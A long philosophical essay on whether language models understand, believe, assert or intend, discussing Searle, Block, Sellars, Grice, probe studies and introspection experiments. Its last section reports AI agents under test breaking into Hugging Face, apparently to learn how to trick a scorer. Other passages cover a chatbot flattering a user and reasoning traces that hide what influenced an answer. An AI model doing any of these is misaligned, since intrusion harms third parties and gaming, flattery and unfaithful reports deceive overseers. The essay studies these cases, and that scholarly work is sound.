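Suppose a language model answers a hundred questions about rain correctly, and two readers disagree about whether it understands what rain is. "It understands what rain is" is a mental-state statement, like T, but it describes a standing ability rather than a single thought. The answers may be excellent evidence for it or hardly any, depending on how meaning and thought are related and on how else the model could have produced them.

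### What each view allows an observer to infer

If statements about meaning conceptually entail statements about thought, an observer who reports "The model told me that umbrellas keep people dry" has already credited the model with a thought. Her report won't persuade anyone who doubts that the model had that thought, just as calling a woman a widow doesn't prove that she was once married. She needs a description that the doubter also accepts, such as "When I typed this question, the screen showed a sentence that means in English that umbrellas keep people dry." Psychologists who study animals take a similar precaution when they write that a rat pressed a lever rather than that it asked for food.

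If thoughts are posited to explain behavior, as Sellars held, an observer can compare that explanation of a model's answers with others. The question and its answer may have appeared in the model's training text. Or the model may rely on a pattern in the wording, such as the longest option in a multiple-choice test usually being right. The answers support attributing thoughts to the model only to the extent that thoughts explain them better than these alternatives do. On Davidson's account, a single answer is also weak evidence, because an interpreter has to find beliefs and meanings that make sense of nearly everything the model prints.

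The observer must also decide whether "understands" is a word like "clock", which applies to anything that does a certain job, or like "gold", which applies only to things with a certain underlying makeup. If it is like "clock", enough outputs in enough different situations would settle whether a system understands. If it is like "gold", outputs are only evidence. Someone would have to discover what understanding consists of in human beings, which nobody has done, and then find out whether the model has the same thing. So two observers could agree about every answer the model will ever give and still disagree about whether it understands.

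### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. An engineer has 100 systems that answer questions about rain. She knows that 20 of them understand the subject and 80 have only memorised answers, but not which are which. The odds that a system understands are therefore 1 to 4. Systems that understand have a 0.95 chance of getting a familiar question right and a 0.80 chance with a novel one. For systems that memorise, the chances are 0.90 and 0.05. If she puts one question of each kind to every system, she can expect these results:

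| Question | Right answers from the 20 that understand | Right answers from the 80 that memorise | Share of right answers that come from understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 19 | 72 | 19 of 91, or 21 per cent |
| Novel | 16 | 4 | 16 of 20, or 80 per cent |

Before she asked anything, the probability that a given system understood was 20 per cent. A right answer to a familiar question leaves it almost unchanged, although the systems that understand nearly always get such questions right. What counts is how much likelier a right answer is from a system that understands than from one that doesn't. She can get the same results by multiplying the original odds by this ratio:

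- Familiar question: 1/4 × 0.95/0.90 ≈ 0.26, which is a probability of about 21 per cent.
- Novel question: 1/4 × 0.80/0.05 = 4, which is a probability of 80 per cent.

Of the 80 systems that answer the novel question wrongly, 4 understand and 76 memorise, so a wrong answer lowers the probability of understanding to 5 per cent.

These results assume that every system either understands or memorises. Suppose instead that 20 of the 80 systems that don't understand use a shortcut in the wording, and that the shortcut works for 80 per cent of the engineer's novel questions. She would then get about 16 right answers from systems that understand, 16 from systems with the shortcut and 3 from the remaining 60. The probability that a successful system understands would be 16 in 35, or 46 per cent. More questions of the same sort won't separate the systems that understand from those with the shortcut,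 because both do equally well on them. She has to guess what the shortcut is and write questions on which it fails. If she could never write one, someone who thinks "understands" is like "clock" would question whether it was a shortcut at all.

It can also be hard to tell whether a question is novel. Someone who invents a riddle about umbrellas can't be sure that nobody has published one like it. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, look for failures by giving models natural variations of simple problems. A failure can also have more than one explanation. If a baker makes 30 rolls, five of them small, and a model says he has 25 to sell, it may have assumed that the questioner mentioned the small ones for a reason.

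### Arguments that no output is enough

In 1980 Searle described a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a closed room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He uses the rules, which identify characters only by their shapes, to choose which ones to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle argued that a computer, too, only follows rules about the shapes of symbols, so no computer understands Chinese merely by running a program.

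Many critics replied that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese. But suppose he says yes when asked in English whether he likes mushrooms, and writes characters that mean no when asked in Chinese. The Chinese answer doesn't express his tastes, so his honest statement that he understands no Chinese may not settle whether anything in him does. This weakens Searle's argument, but it doesn't show that something in him understands Chinese.

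Other critics proposed putting the program in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle thought this conceded his point, since it added something to the program. He also said it wouldn't help, because the man would only receive more characters, without knowing that some of them came from a camera. A third group imagined a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied that a simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and that understanding depends on what brains have the power to cause. This reply works if understanding is like rain. But a simulated calculation gives the right total, and if understanding is more like calculating, a good enough simulation of it would be actual understanding.

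In 1981, Ned Block argued against judging whether a system is intelligent by its outputs alone. He imagined a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible conversation of up to an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would pass any conversation test of up to an hour, but Block concluded that all the intelligence it displayed belonged to its programmers.

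Nobody could build such a machine. If a person could choose among just 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 20 turns, the machine would need replies for 10⁶⁰ different conversations, which is more than the number of atoms in the Sun. Block knew this, and answered that his argument was about what intelligence is, so he needed only a machine that we can coherently describe. Someone who defines understanding as performance has to say that this machine understands, or add a condition about how a system arrives at its answers. But an observer who treats outputs as evidence of understanding can largely ignore Block's machine as an explanation of those outputs, because she knows that the model in front of her isn't one.

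Block's and Searle's arguments also differ on what would settle whether a model understands. Block allowed that a computer with the right kind of processing might be intelligent, so he would want to know how the model works. If Searle was right, even a complete description of the model's program wouldn't show that it understands.

### Sellars's three transitions in a model

Sellars explained meaning by the ways speakers go from perception to words, from words to other words and from words to action. A model that handles only text is good at going from words to other words. It can go from "It is raining" to "The street will be wet", but it can't see rain and report it, or respond to "It is raining" by putting on boots.

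A text-only model does have transitions of all three types when the subject is language itself. Sellars pointed out that a speaker who has learned to talk about words can respond to a written sum with "This is a '2 + 2 = 4'", just as she responds to a table with "This is a table". She can also decide to say a sentence and then say it. Similarly, the model can respond to a poem with "This is a sonnet", and it can print "I'll give three examples" and then give three. If roles determine meaning, its word "sonnet" is closer in meaning to ours than its word "rain" is.

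A text-only model may still understand something about rain. A man blind from birth can't respond to red things by saying "red", but he can know that blood is red and that drivers must stop at a red light. He is part of a community whose other members can see the colour, and he has other senses. A text-only model may share the community's word, but it has no other senses to make up for what it lacks.

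A model given a camera and control of a house might respond to drops on the lens with "It is raining", infer that the carpet will get wet, print "I'll close the skylight" and send a signal that closes it. This is an example of each transition, but a role is a pattern, so the observer has to check other cases, such as whether the system takes back "It is raining" when shown that the drops came from the neighbour's hose, and whether it closes the skylight when the news of rain arrives in Spanish. Sellars also counted what Wittgenstein called "knowing how to go on" among the patterns essential to language, so the observer needs to test cases unlike those the developers used.

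Developers who adjust a model to favour answers that people rate highly are rather like the parents and teachers in Sellars's account of training. But Sellars thought that a speaker becomes a full member of the linguistic community only when she can also criticise how she and others use words.

Inferentialists have put more weight on inferences from one statement to another. Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) reports that Piantadosi and Hill appealed to the roles that concepts play inside large language models (LLMs) to dismiss the worry that these models lack contact with the world. In 2024, Arai and Tsugawa proposed Brandom's account of meaning as a suitable theory for language models. But on Brandom's account, speakers have to answer for what they say, and a model that gives up a true claim as readily as a false one whenever a user objects isn't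 answering for either.

Rosenthal is more sceptical. He suggests that a holistic account of thought, on which the content of each thought depends on its connections with others, may help explain the shortcomings of language models, whose "dispositional connections" are "highly limited and local". He gives no evidence for this passing remark, but Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment that illustrates it. Researchers altered the model GPT-J so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The change spread to some related outputs, such as advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but the model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". GPT-J is small by current standards, and altering one fact from outside may leave gaps that ordinary training wouldn't, so the experiment doesn't show how common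 such local connections are in newer systems.

### Explaining a concept and using it

A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly usually assumes that the pupil can recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask when this assumption is justified. They represent an interpretation of a concept as a function, *f*, which assigns 1 to everything the interpretation counts as a valid example or definition and 0 to everything else. The correct interpretation is *f\**. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. For instance, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A small set of questions, which they call a keystone, can therefore be enough to show that a person's *f* is *f\**. If a model answers the keystone questions correctly but its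 *f* differs from *f\** elsewhere, they call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce an example of it, and 40 per cent of the time when asked to edit one. They were wrong a little over a quarter of the time when deciding whether something was an example. The paper reports this rate as 0.55 because it doubles the figure so that guessing would score 1.

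A request for a definition is what the engineer would call a familiar question. Textbooks contain thousands of definitions of a sonnet, so a model can produce one even if it can't use it. The study shows that, in these models, a good definition of a concept was poor evidence that they could apply it. But the models recognised examples much better than chance, so the study doesn't show that they had no grasp of the concepts.

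*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study by Mancoridis and colleagues has no human results for comparison. Both points are fair. A medical student may recite the definition of a heart murmur and miss one in a patient, so even for people a definition is not a reliable keystone, or test of understanding. But that doesn't give us a reason to trust the models' definitions more. Mancoridis and colleagues also simulated a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and it predicted further success only slightly better.

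In another test, the researchers had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then checked in a separate conversation whether each model agreed with its earlier output. This is close to the self-criticism that Sellars expected of a mature speaker. GPT-4o disagreed with itself about 32 per cent of the time, while o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, did so less than 2 per cent of the time. Yet when models wrote, answered and marked their own exam-style questions, o3-mini's marks differed from the expected ones about a third of the time. The critic finds this puzzling. It may be partly because the researchers also asked for slightly wrong answers, so a model that accidentally wrote a right answer and marked it as right would count as inconsistent.

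The seven main models also included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL and two from DeepSeek. All seven date from 2024 and early 2025. Nobody appears to have published a retest on newer models, so the percentages may not apply to the ones people use now.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) still found a similar gap, this time between how well models identify what a character in a story knows and how well they apply it. A model might recognise that a woman doesn't know her milk has gone sour and still predict that she will pour it away. On a set of stories called SimpleToM, a Llama model identified the mental state 99.4 per cent of the time but answered only 27.5 per cent of the applied questions correctly. The gap for other models was as small as 21 percentage points. On another set, OpenToM, no gap was larger than 8.5 points, and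 changing how the models approached the questions closed part of the gap. So a low score could mean either that a model lacks an ability or that it has the ability but doesn't use it until someone prompts it in the right way.

### Looking for beliefs inside a model

When a model's outputs don't show which explanation is right, an observer can examine its internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein give several reasons for doing so. We can find out which of two claims a person thinks more likely by offering her a dollar if the one she picks is true, but this doesn't work with a model, which has no use for money. A model also doesn't share our evolutionary history, so we can't assume, as we do with other people, that similar behaviour has similar causes. Researchers can, however, read and change every number inside a model, whereas they have no comparable access to a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein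 also thought that models provided little behaviour to go on, but this is less true of models that now write and run programs or control other software.

The usual instrument is a probe, a small separate program that receives numbers from inside the model as it processes a sentence. From these alone, the probe has to work out whether the model treats the sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief:

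- **Accuracy:** what the probe finds is mostly true on subjects where the model should know the truth.
- **Coherence:** it doesn't change when someone rewords the sentence, and it fits together logically, so that a model that believes "Paris is in France" disbelieves "Paris is not in France".
- **Uniformity:** the same internal representation works for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and people.
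- **Use:** the model relies on the representation when it produces its output.

Earlier work by Levinstein and Herrmann shows why accuracy isn't enough to establish that a probe detects truth. Other researchers had built probes that seemed to detect true sentences very well, but their test sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently found something that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences. Coherence isn't enough either, because a probe could be detecting the sentences that most Westerners believe, which might also be reasonably consistent with one another.

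To test for use, researchers have to intervene on a model's internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain rather than a newspaper. A researcher finds the internal state that seems to mark "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as true and changes it to the one for false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that state. Researchers have run experiments like this, but nobody understands a model's workings well enough to test for use on every subject. One team also found that models seemed to mark truth differently in positive and negative statements about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity.

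Chalmers wants to build a "thought logging" system, which would list what an AI system believes, wants and supposes from moment to moment. In an early draft, he gives the example of a chess program whose log contains the goal of winning, the judgement that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of moving it there. Such a log needs whole propositions and the system's attitudes towards them. If a researcher finds only that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active, she doesn't know whether the system represents killing humans or not killing them, or whether it has this as a goal or as a belief about what somebody else has done.

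Existing methods provide parts of a log of an AI system's beliefs and other attitudes. For example, researchers who analysed Claude 3 Sonnet found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model talked about the bridge repeatedly. But other bridges could also activate the feature, and the feature represents a concept rather than a belief. Chalmers expects the full project to take decades.

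One experiment comes close to finding beliefs in a network. Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to identify how it represented the board. They then changed its internal representation of square e4 from a black tile to a white one. The network's next moves suited a board with a white tile there, which suggests that its moves depended on something like a model of the board.

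### Who needs to look inside

For someone who equates understanding with performance, evidence about a model's internals is useful only for predicting its outputs. If a probe fails on negations, for example, she has reason to think the model may answer questions containing "not" badly, without having to ask them all. But if she already knew how the model would respond in every situation, a probe would add nothing to her evidence about whether the model understands.

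Jones's theory says that inner episodes cause speech, so a follower of Sellars who takes it seriously would still ask which episodes caused a speaker's words. Two speakers could say the same things for different reasons. In an example from Sellars, Jones says "All men are mortal, so no non-mortals are men." Smith reasons that if he is entitled to the first statement then he is entitled to the second, and makes both statements. They say the same two sentences in the same order, but only Jones infers one from the other. If Smith kept his extra steps to himself, a listener couldn't tell the difference.

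The same problem arises with models that print their reasoning before an answer. Printed reasoning looks like what Sellars called thinking-out-loud, on which he modeled thought, and if it were accurate, it would be a log of how the model reached its answer. But Chalmers cites research suggesting that models often print false explanations of their own answers. To find out whether the printed steps led to the answer, someone has to examine or change what happens inside the model, as the researchers did with the Othello network. Their experiment tested a posit in the way Jones would want. The researchers supposed that an inner state represented the board, predicted what would happen if they altered it, and found that their prediction was correct.

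A Sellarsian needs to find only inner states whose causes and effects parallel those of remarks, and nothing about those states has to resemble a brain. Researchers already look for such causes and effects, because they decide what an internal state represents partly by what causes it and partly by how it affects the output. On Sellars's cruder view, Verbal Behaviorism, candid speech is itself thinking, so the inner states matter less, but someone still has to show that the speech is candid.

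Not everyone would accept such states as thoughts. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation, so a model without one might still have beliefs. Chisholm could object, conversely, that a state which reliably accompanies rain is no more about rain than smoke is about fire. He took the aboutness of thought as basic, so he left no test for recognising it in a machine. Chalmers avoids the dispute by proposing "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense even a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal of 70. Researchers could complete a log of such attitudes for a language model, and T would remain as controversial as before. They couldn't settle T by comparing that log with a human one either, since nobody has more than fragments of a human log.

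## What a system's outputs can show about whether it intends anything

A chatbot that prints "It is raining in Bergen" has produced a meaningful English sentence, and further questions might show that it understands what rain is. But neither the sentence's meaning nor that understanding would show what the sentence was for. A woman who says the same words may be warning a friend, practising her pronunciation or trying to keep somebody indoors, and she understands rain equally well each time. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, finds it easier to make progress by asking about reasons than about understanding. People usually ask a question because they want to know something and think their hearer may know it. A language model also produces questions and answers, but it may have no reasons of its own for doing so.

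Speaker meaning, assertion and lying all seem to depend on what the speaker intends. On Grice's account, speaker meaning consists of intentions. Someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone understands the sentence but, as Williams and Bayne point out in *Chatting with Bots* (2024), hasn't asserted anything. A false answer is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and presents it as true. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer to call chatbots' false answers bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, because the models are indifferent to the truth of their output. This is a weaker charge than lying because it doesn't require the speaker to believe that the answer is false.

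Some philosophers think that even sentence meaning requires intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's outputs could have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, which they think it cannot plausibly have. The page from the faulty photocopier is a problem for this view, because it seems to keep its meaning although the photocopier intends nothing. But if they are right, anyone who grants that a model's sentences are meaningful must also grant that the model has intentions.

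### Grice's clauses and a chatbot's answer

Suppose a user asks whether she will need an umbrella, and the chatbot prints "It is raining in Bergen". For the chatbot to mean this in Grice's sense, it must at least intend her to believe that it is raining there. Something in the system would have to represent her having this belief as a goal, and the system would have to print the words because they would help achieve it. A smoke alarm doesn't meet this condition. Its makers want people to believe that there is a fire when it sounds, but the alarm makes the same noise in an empty house.

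A chatbot adapts more than an alarm does. Suppose it tells a user that it is raining in Bergen, and she replies that she didn't know there was *training* there. The chatbot will probably tell her that she misread the word. This is some evidence that it aims to get the fact across to her, but it is not conclusive, because a system that had only learned how people usually respond to misreadings would print the same correction. Grice's later account of meaning instead requires the chatbot to intend her to think that the chatbot believes it is raining, so the system would have to represent itself as having beliefs.

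Grice's second clause requires the chatbot to intend her to recognise the first intention. To do that, it would have to represent what she thinks about its aims as well as what she thinks about the weather. Williams and Bayne judged in 2024 that models' ability to reason about other people's minds was at best brittle. They also cite doubts about whether adults usually form such complicated intentions in conversation. If adults don't, a chatbot's failure to form them would not distinguish it from us.

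One could test whether a system can tell open communication from hidden influence. A user might ask a chatbot how to get her husband to notice the rain without his realising that she wants him to. If the chatbot suggests leaving a wet umbrella in the hall, and suggests telling him directly when she has no reason for secrecy, it can apply Grice's distinction to other people. But the clause is about the chatbot's own intentions towards the user, and such advice doesn't show that it has any.

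The third clause requires the chatbot to intend her to believe that it is raining partly *because* she recognises what it intends. But she may rely on the chatbot as people rely on thermometers, without supposing that it is trying to tell her anything. If the system represents her as thinking that it has no intentions, it can hardly intend her to be persuaded by recognising them. The clause could therefore fail for her and hold for another user who thinks of the chatbot as a friend, even if the same process produces the same sentence for both.

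That result may be a reason to doubt the clause. A station announcer might know that every passenger takes her live voice for a recording. When she says the train is late, she surely means that it is late, although she can't expect the passengers to recognise any intention of hers. A Gricean could reply that they recognise *somebody's* intention to inform them, perhaps the railway's. But a Gricean could give the same reply about a chatbot, whose users may recognise only its developers' intention that it inform people.

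### Whether chatbots assert anything

Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. First, supplying information is arguably part of what chatbots are for, and people keep using them because they do it well enough. Second, chatbots seem to switch between stating facts, telling stories, quoting and asking questions. Making something up is a fault in a reply to a factual question, but not in a story that a user requested. Third, chatbots defend and explain their outputs, and withdraw them when someone shows that they are wrong, much as people do with their assertions.

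Critics say that chatbots cannot make assertions because they lack the understanding, the beliefs and intentions, or the grasp of other minds that assertion requires. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn raise a different objection in *AI assertion*. They hold that an asserter's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and that those it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to continue text fails the first requirement, because the function of its outputs is only to be probable continuations. Models trained further to give accurate answers may meet it.

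As Williams and Bayne explain, the second requirement has three parts:

1. Other people keep track of how credible the speaker is.
2. The speaker is sensitive to their doing so.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Butlin and Viebahn think that chatbots meet the first condition, having a record, and that some may meet the second, responding to that record, since people's ratings shape a model during training. The third condition is that losing credibility is bad for the system. To show why it is necessary, they imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions, yet nobody would say that it makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it. They suggest that a system would have to be conscious, or care about something, before losing credibility could be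 bad for it, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything.

The third part may be too strict. A dying man who tells his family where he buried some money has asserted that the money is there, even though he has nothing to lose if they later find that he made it up. Butlin and Viebahn can answer that he is the kind of being people can sanction, even if it is too late to sanction him. Whether or not that answer works, their requirements don't include Grice's intentions. A system with interests might make assertions without intending anyone to recognise its intentions, so evidence of assertion would not automatically be evidence of speaker meaning.

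Williams and Bayne favour a position in between. When a toddler answers "Zoo!" to the question of what she did today, she has some of the abilities that assertion requires and others only in part. They call this proto-assertion and say that chatbots do it too, though with different strengths and gaps. Some of their evidence comes from experiments on models' internal states. Marks and Tegmark found that shifting a pattern of internal activity in two Llama models made them treat false statements as true, and that the opposite shift made them treat true statements as false. Todd and colleagues found compact internal states that represent tasks, such as translating from English to Spanish or finding a word's opposite. Inserting one of these states could start the task, and disrupting it could stop the task. Williams and Bayne suggest that such states may serve some of the functions of intentions.

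The task states resemble intentions in guiding what happens next, but they concern what to do with a text, whereas Grice's clauses concern an effect on a person. The toddler comparison is also less helpful, because a chatbot isn't at an early stage of the same development. A toddler is acquiring all the parts of assertion together and will soon have them, while a chatbot can defend a claim better than most adults and yet have nothing at stake in it.

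Proponents of the main rival views do not attribute assertions to the machine. One view is that a chatbot speaks on someone else's behalf, like an eight-year-old whose father sends her to the shop to ask for flour. Williams and Bayne object that usually no one is in the father's position, because nobody has decided what a general-purpose chatbot should tell a particular user. The other view, which they attribute to Mallory, is that users treat the chatbot as a fictional character who makes assertions, as children treat a cardboard box as a fire engine. Williams and Bayne reply that the only real difference between a chatbot and a pocket calculator would then be that the chatbot is a better prop.

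Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, asks who is responsible for what a chatbot says. He rejects the view that it speaks as a proxy and thinks that responsibility seems to fall on the chatbot itself. He concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility. The problem is less pressing when a company deploys a chatbot in its own name. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for what its website's chatbot had told a passenger about refunds for bereavement fares, although no employee had intended to make that claim. The ruling shows that a commitment can exist without an intention, which fits Brandom's account of assertion better than Grice's.

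### Whose intention it would be

Interpretationists can attribute intentions more directly, because on their view a system has intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Dennett's claim that a system whose behaviour people can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

*AI Wellbeing* applies interpretationism to characters that Park and colleagues created for a simulated town in 2023. Each character ran on a language model and had a stored description and a growing memory, both written in English. One character's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the software used the characters' goals to determine what they should attend to. An observer can predict much of what this character will do by assuming that it wants to hold a party and believes that guests will come only if invited.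 According to interpretationism, that is enough for the character to have the desire and the belief.

The same method can count against a flattering attribution. When ChatGPT praised passages in an essay that Amanda Guinzburg had never sent it, "It wants her approval" predicts the reply better than "It wants to help her." Interpretationists can therefore find out that they were wrong about what a system wants.

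Critics think interpretationism makes intentions too easy to have. People predict a chess program's moves by supposing that it wants to win, and they could predict Block's machine, with its list of conversations, just as well in this way. Lederman and Mahowald accept that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have attitudes, and say that having them doesn't require consciousness or intelligence. An interpretationist who looks only at behaviour has no reason to deny that Block's machine has intentions. Internal representations would matter to anyone who wants to deny this, and Goldstein and Levinstein investigate them, along with models' dispositions to act, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*

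Someone who accepts the view still has to decide what has the intention. In Park's town, a language model was behind every character, but only some wanted to give a party. The desire can't simply belong to the model, or the model would have had all the characters' desires at once, including any that conflicted. Schmidt (2023) argued in *You've never talked to a language model* that a model doesn't take part in a conversation and doesn't know which participant it is. If someone turned the board around in the middle of a chess game, two human players would be confused, but two chess engines would play on just as well. Similarly, a model that has learned only to continue text can print the user's next question as easily as the chatbot's next answer.

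The intention might belong to the character a chatbot plays, but if it guides real actions, it also belongs to something real. Fictional characters' intentions ordinarily don't guide real actions, as with Iago's intention to ruin Othello, but a chatbot's character may control an email account. Similarly, if an actor playing a pickpocket takes real wallets from the audience, the actor intends to take them too. For a chatbot, the best candidate for what has the intention is probably the running process, meaning the model as it works through one conversation or task with that conversation's text and tools. This process lasts long enough to pursue an aim, and its behaviour is usually consistent enough for an interpreter to explain.

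One difficulty with this answer is that a company could replace the model halfway through a conversation, and the new model would continue from the text. If the first model had produced a promise to finish with a joke, the new model might still produce one, but only because the promise was in its input. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether anything besides the text carries an intention forward.

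### Aiming at a word before printing it

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. They gave it a first line that ended in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, they found internal activity representing "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhyme with it. The model then wrote a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", which doesn't rhyme.

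These results are hard to explain if the model picks each word without regard to what comes later. A state that represented the last word of the line affected the words before it, and when the researchers changed that state, the rest of the line changed to fit. This is much of what people mean by intending to end a line with "rabbit". But it falls well short of meeting Grice's first clause, because the aim concerned a word in a poem rather than what a reader would believe.

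Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, investigated whether a model can also tell if it meant to say something. He showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but he wrote the reply himself with a random word, such as "bread", a technique called prefilling. He then asked whether the model had meant to say the word or had said it by accident. The models typically answered that it was an accident.

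A model could work this out by rereading the conversation and noticing that "bread" doesn't fit. To test this, Lindsey took a pattern of internal activity associated with "bread" and added it to the model's activity while it was reading the sentence, before the planted reply. The model then often claimed that it had meant to say "bread". He repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and planted words. As a control, he added the pattern for an unrelated word to check that the interference alone wasn't responsible. Adding the right pattern *after* the planted word didn't have a similar effect, so the model's answer depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this most strongly.

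When the model accepted "bread", it also made up a reason why the word had come to mind. People do something similar. In a Swedish experiment published in 2005, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. So a mistake of this kind shows that "I meant to say it" is poor evidence when nothing else supports it, but not that the speaker never has intentions.

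Lindsey puts "intentions" in quotation marks and explains that he means a representation of the output the model predicts. Predicting is usually different from intending. A man with a cold may predict that he will sneeze without intending to. In a language model the two are harder to separate, because the state that predicts the next word also leads the model to print it. But the state in this experiment is at most an intention to produce a word, which Sellars's parrot might also have. Lindsey stresses that these abilities are unreliable. In a related test, he told the models that he might insert a "thought" into their activity and asked whether they noticed one. Even under the best conditions, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named it only about 20 per cent of the time, although they almost never reported a thought when he had inserted nothing.

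Later studies used more natural cases than a random word. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang (2026) identified questions on which a model consistently took one side, then planted replies that took the other. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 per cent of these replies and never wrongly disowned one of its own. Models often returned to their usual position without comment, much as a speaker may correct a slip of the tongue without mentioning it. In longer tasks, however, whether models disowned the planted text depended strongly on features such as hidden formatting details, which have little to do with what the models had intended.

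*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) examines replies whose opening words were planted to make a model behave less safely than it otherwise would. The ten models tested described an average of 25.3 per cent of these replies as intended. These descriptions may not all be plainly false, since the model produced the rest of each reply itself.

How researchers question the model also matters. In one experiment, *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) instructs the model to look for an abrupt change of style and to consider whether the opening sounds like its own voice. An editor could spot a forged paragraph this way without having written any of the text. Lindsey's method gives better evidence about intention because he changed the model's earlier state without changing the text.

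### Reasons that a model prints

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and it often includes statements of purpose, such as "I should check the dates first". In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time.

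An explanation can be true even if it leaves something out. A shopper who says she bought a coat because it was warm may not mention that it was next to the till, but the warmth may still have mattered to her. The study therefore counts most strongly against conclusions drawn from what a model's reasoning omits. A model whose reasoning never mentions a wish to please the user may still have been trying to do so. Reasoning that does mention a purpose is better evidence that the model has it, provided that the model also acts as something with that purpose would.

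### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and printed reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

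The agents had been working on a hacking test in which each had to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had succeeded. Many of them had tasks that turned out to be impossible. Wijk and colleagues concluded that in the attack the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that OpenAI's first account gave a more obvious explanation, that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

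What the agents already knew supports this conclusion. Within hours of making contact, they had found a way to work out the flag for any of their tasks. But they believed that the scorer would read their records and fail anyone who had got the flag improperly. Some warned newcomers not to look at it, which makes sense if they wanted a passing score and thought that seeing the flag would disqualify them, but not if they only wanted answers. As far as the investigators know, the agents were wrong about the scorer, and OpenAI had not set up such a check.

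Davidson's interpreter would reason in the same way, attributing a desire and a false belief because together they make sense of what the agents did and printed, as she did with Kurt and the hose. For an interpretationist, the agents really had the motive. It is less clear who had it. About 700 agents joined in, and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that their printed reasons varied. The most common was to learn about the scorer in order to trick it, but some agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and equipment that the group could share. Although one internal model was responsible for most of the activity, this variation makes it more accurate to attribute motives to individual agents than to the model.

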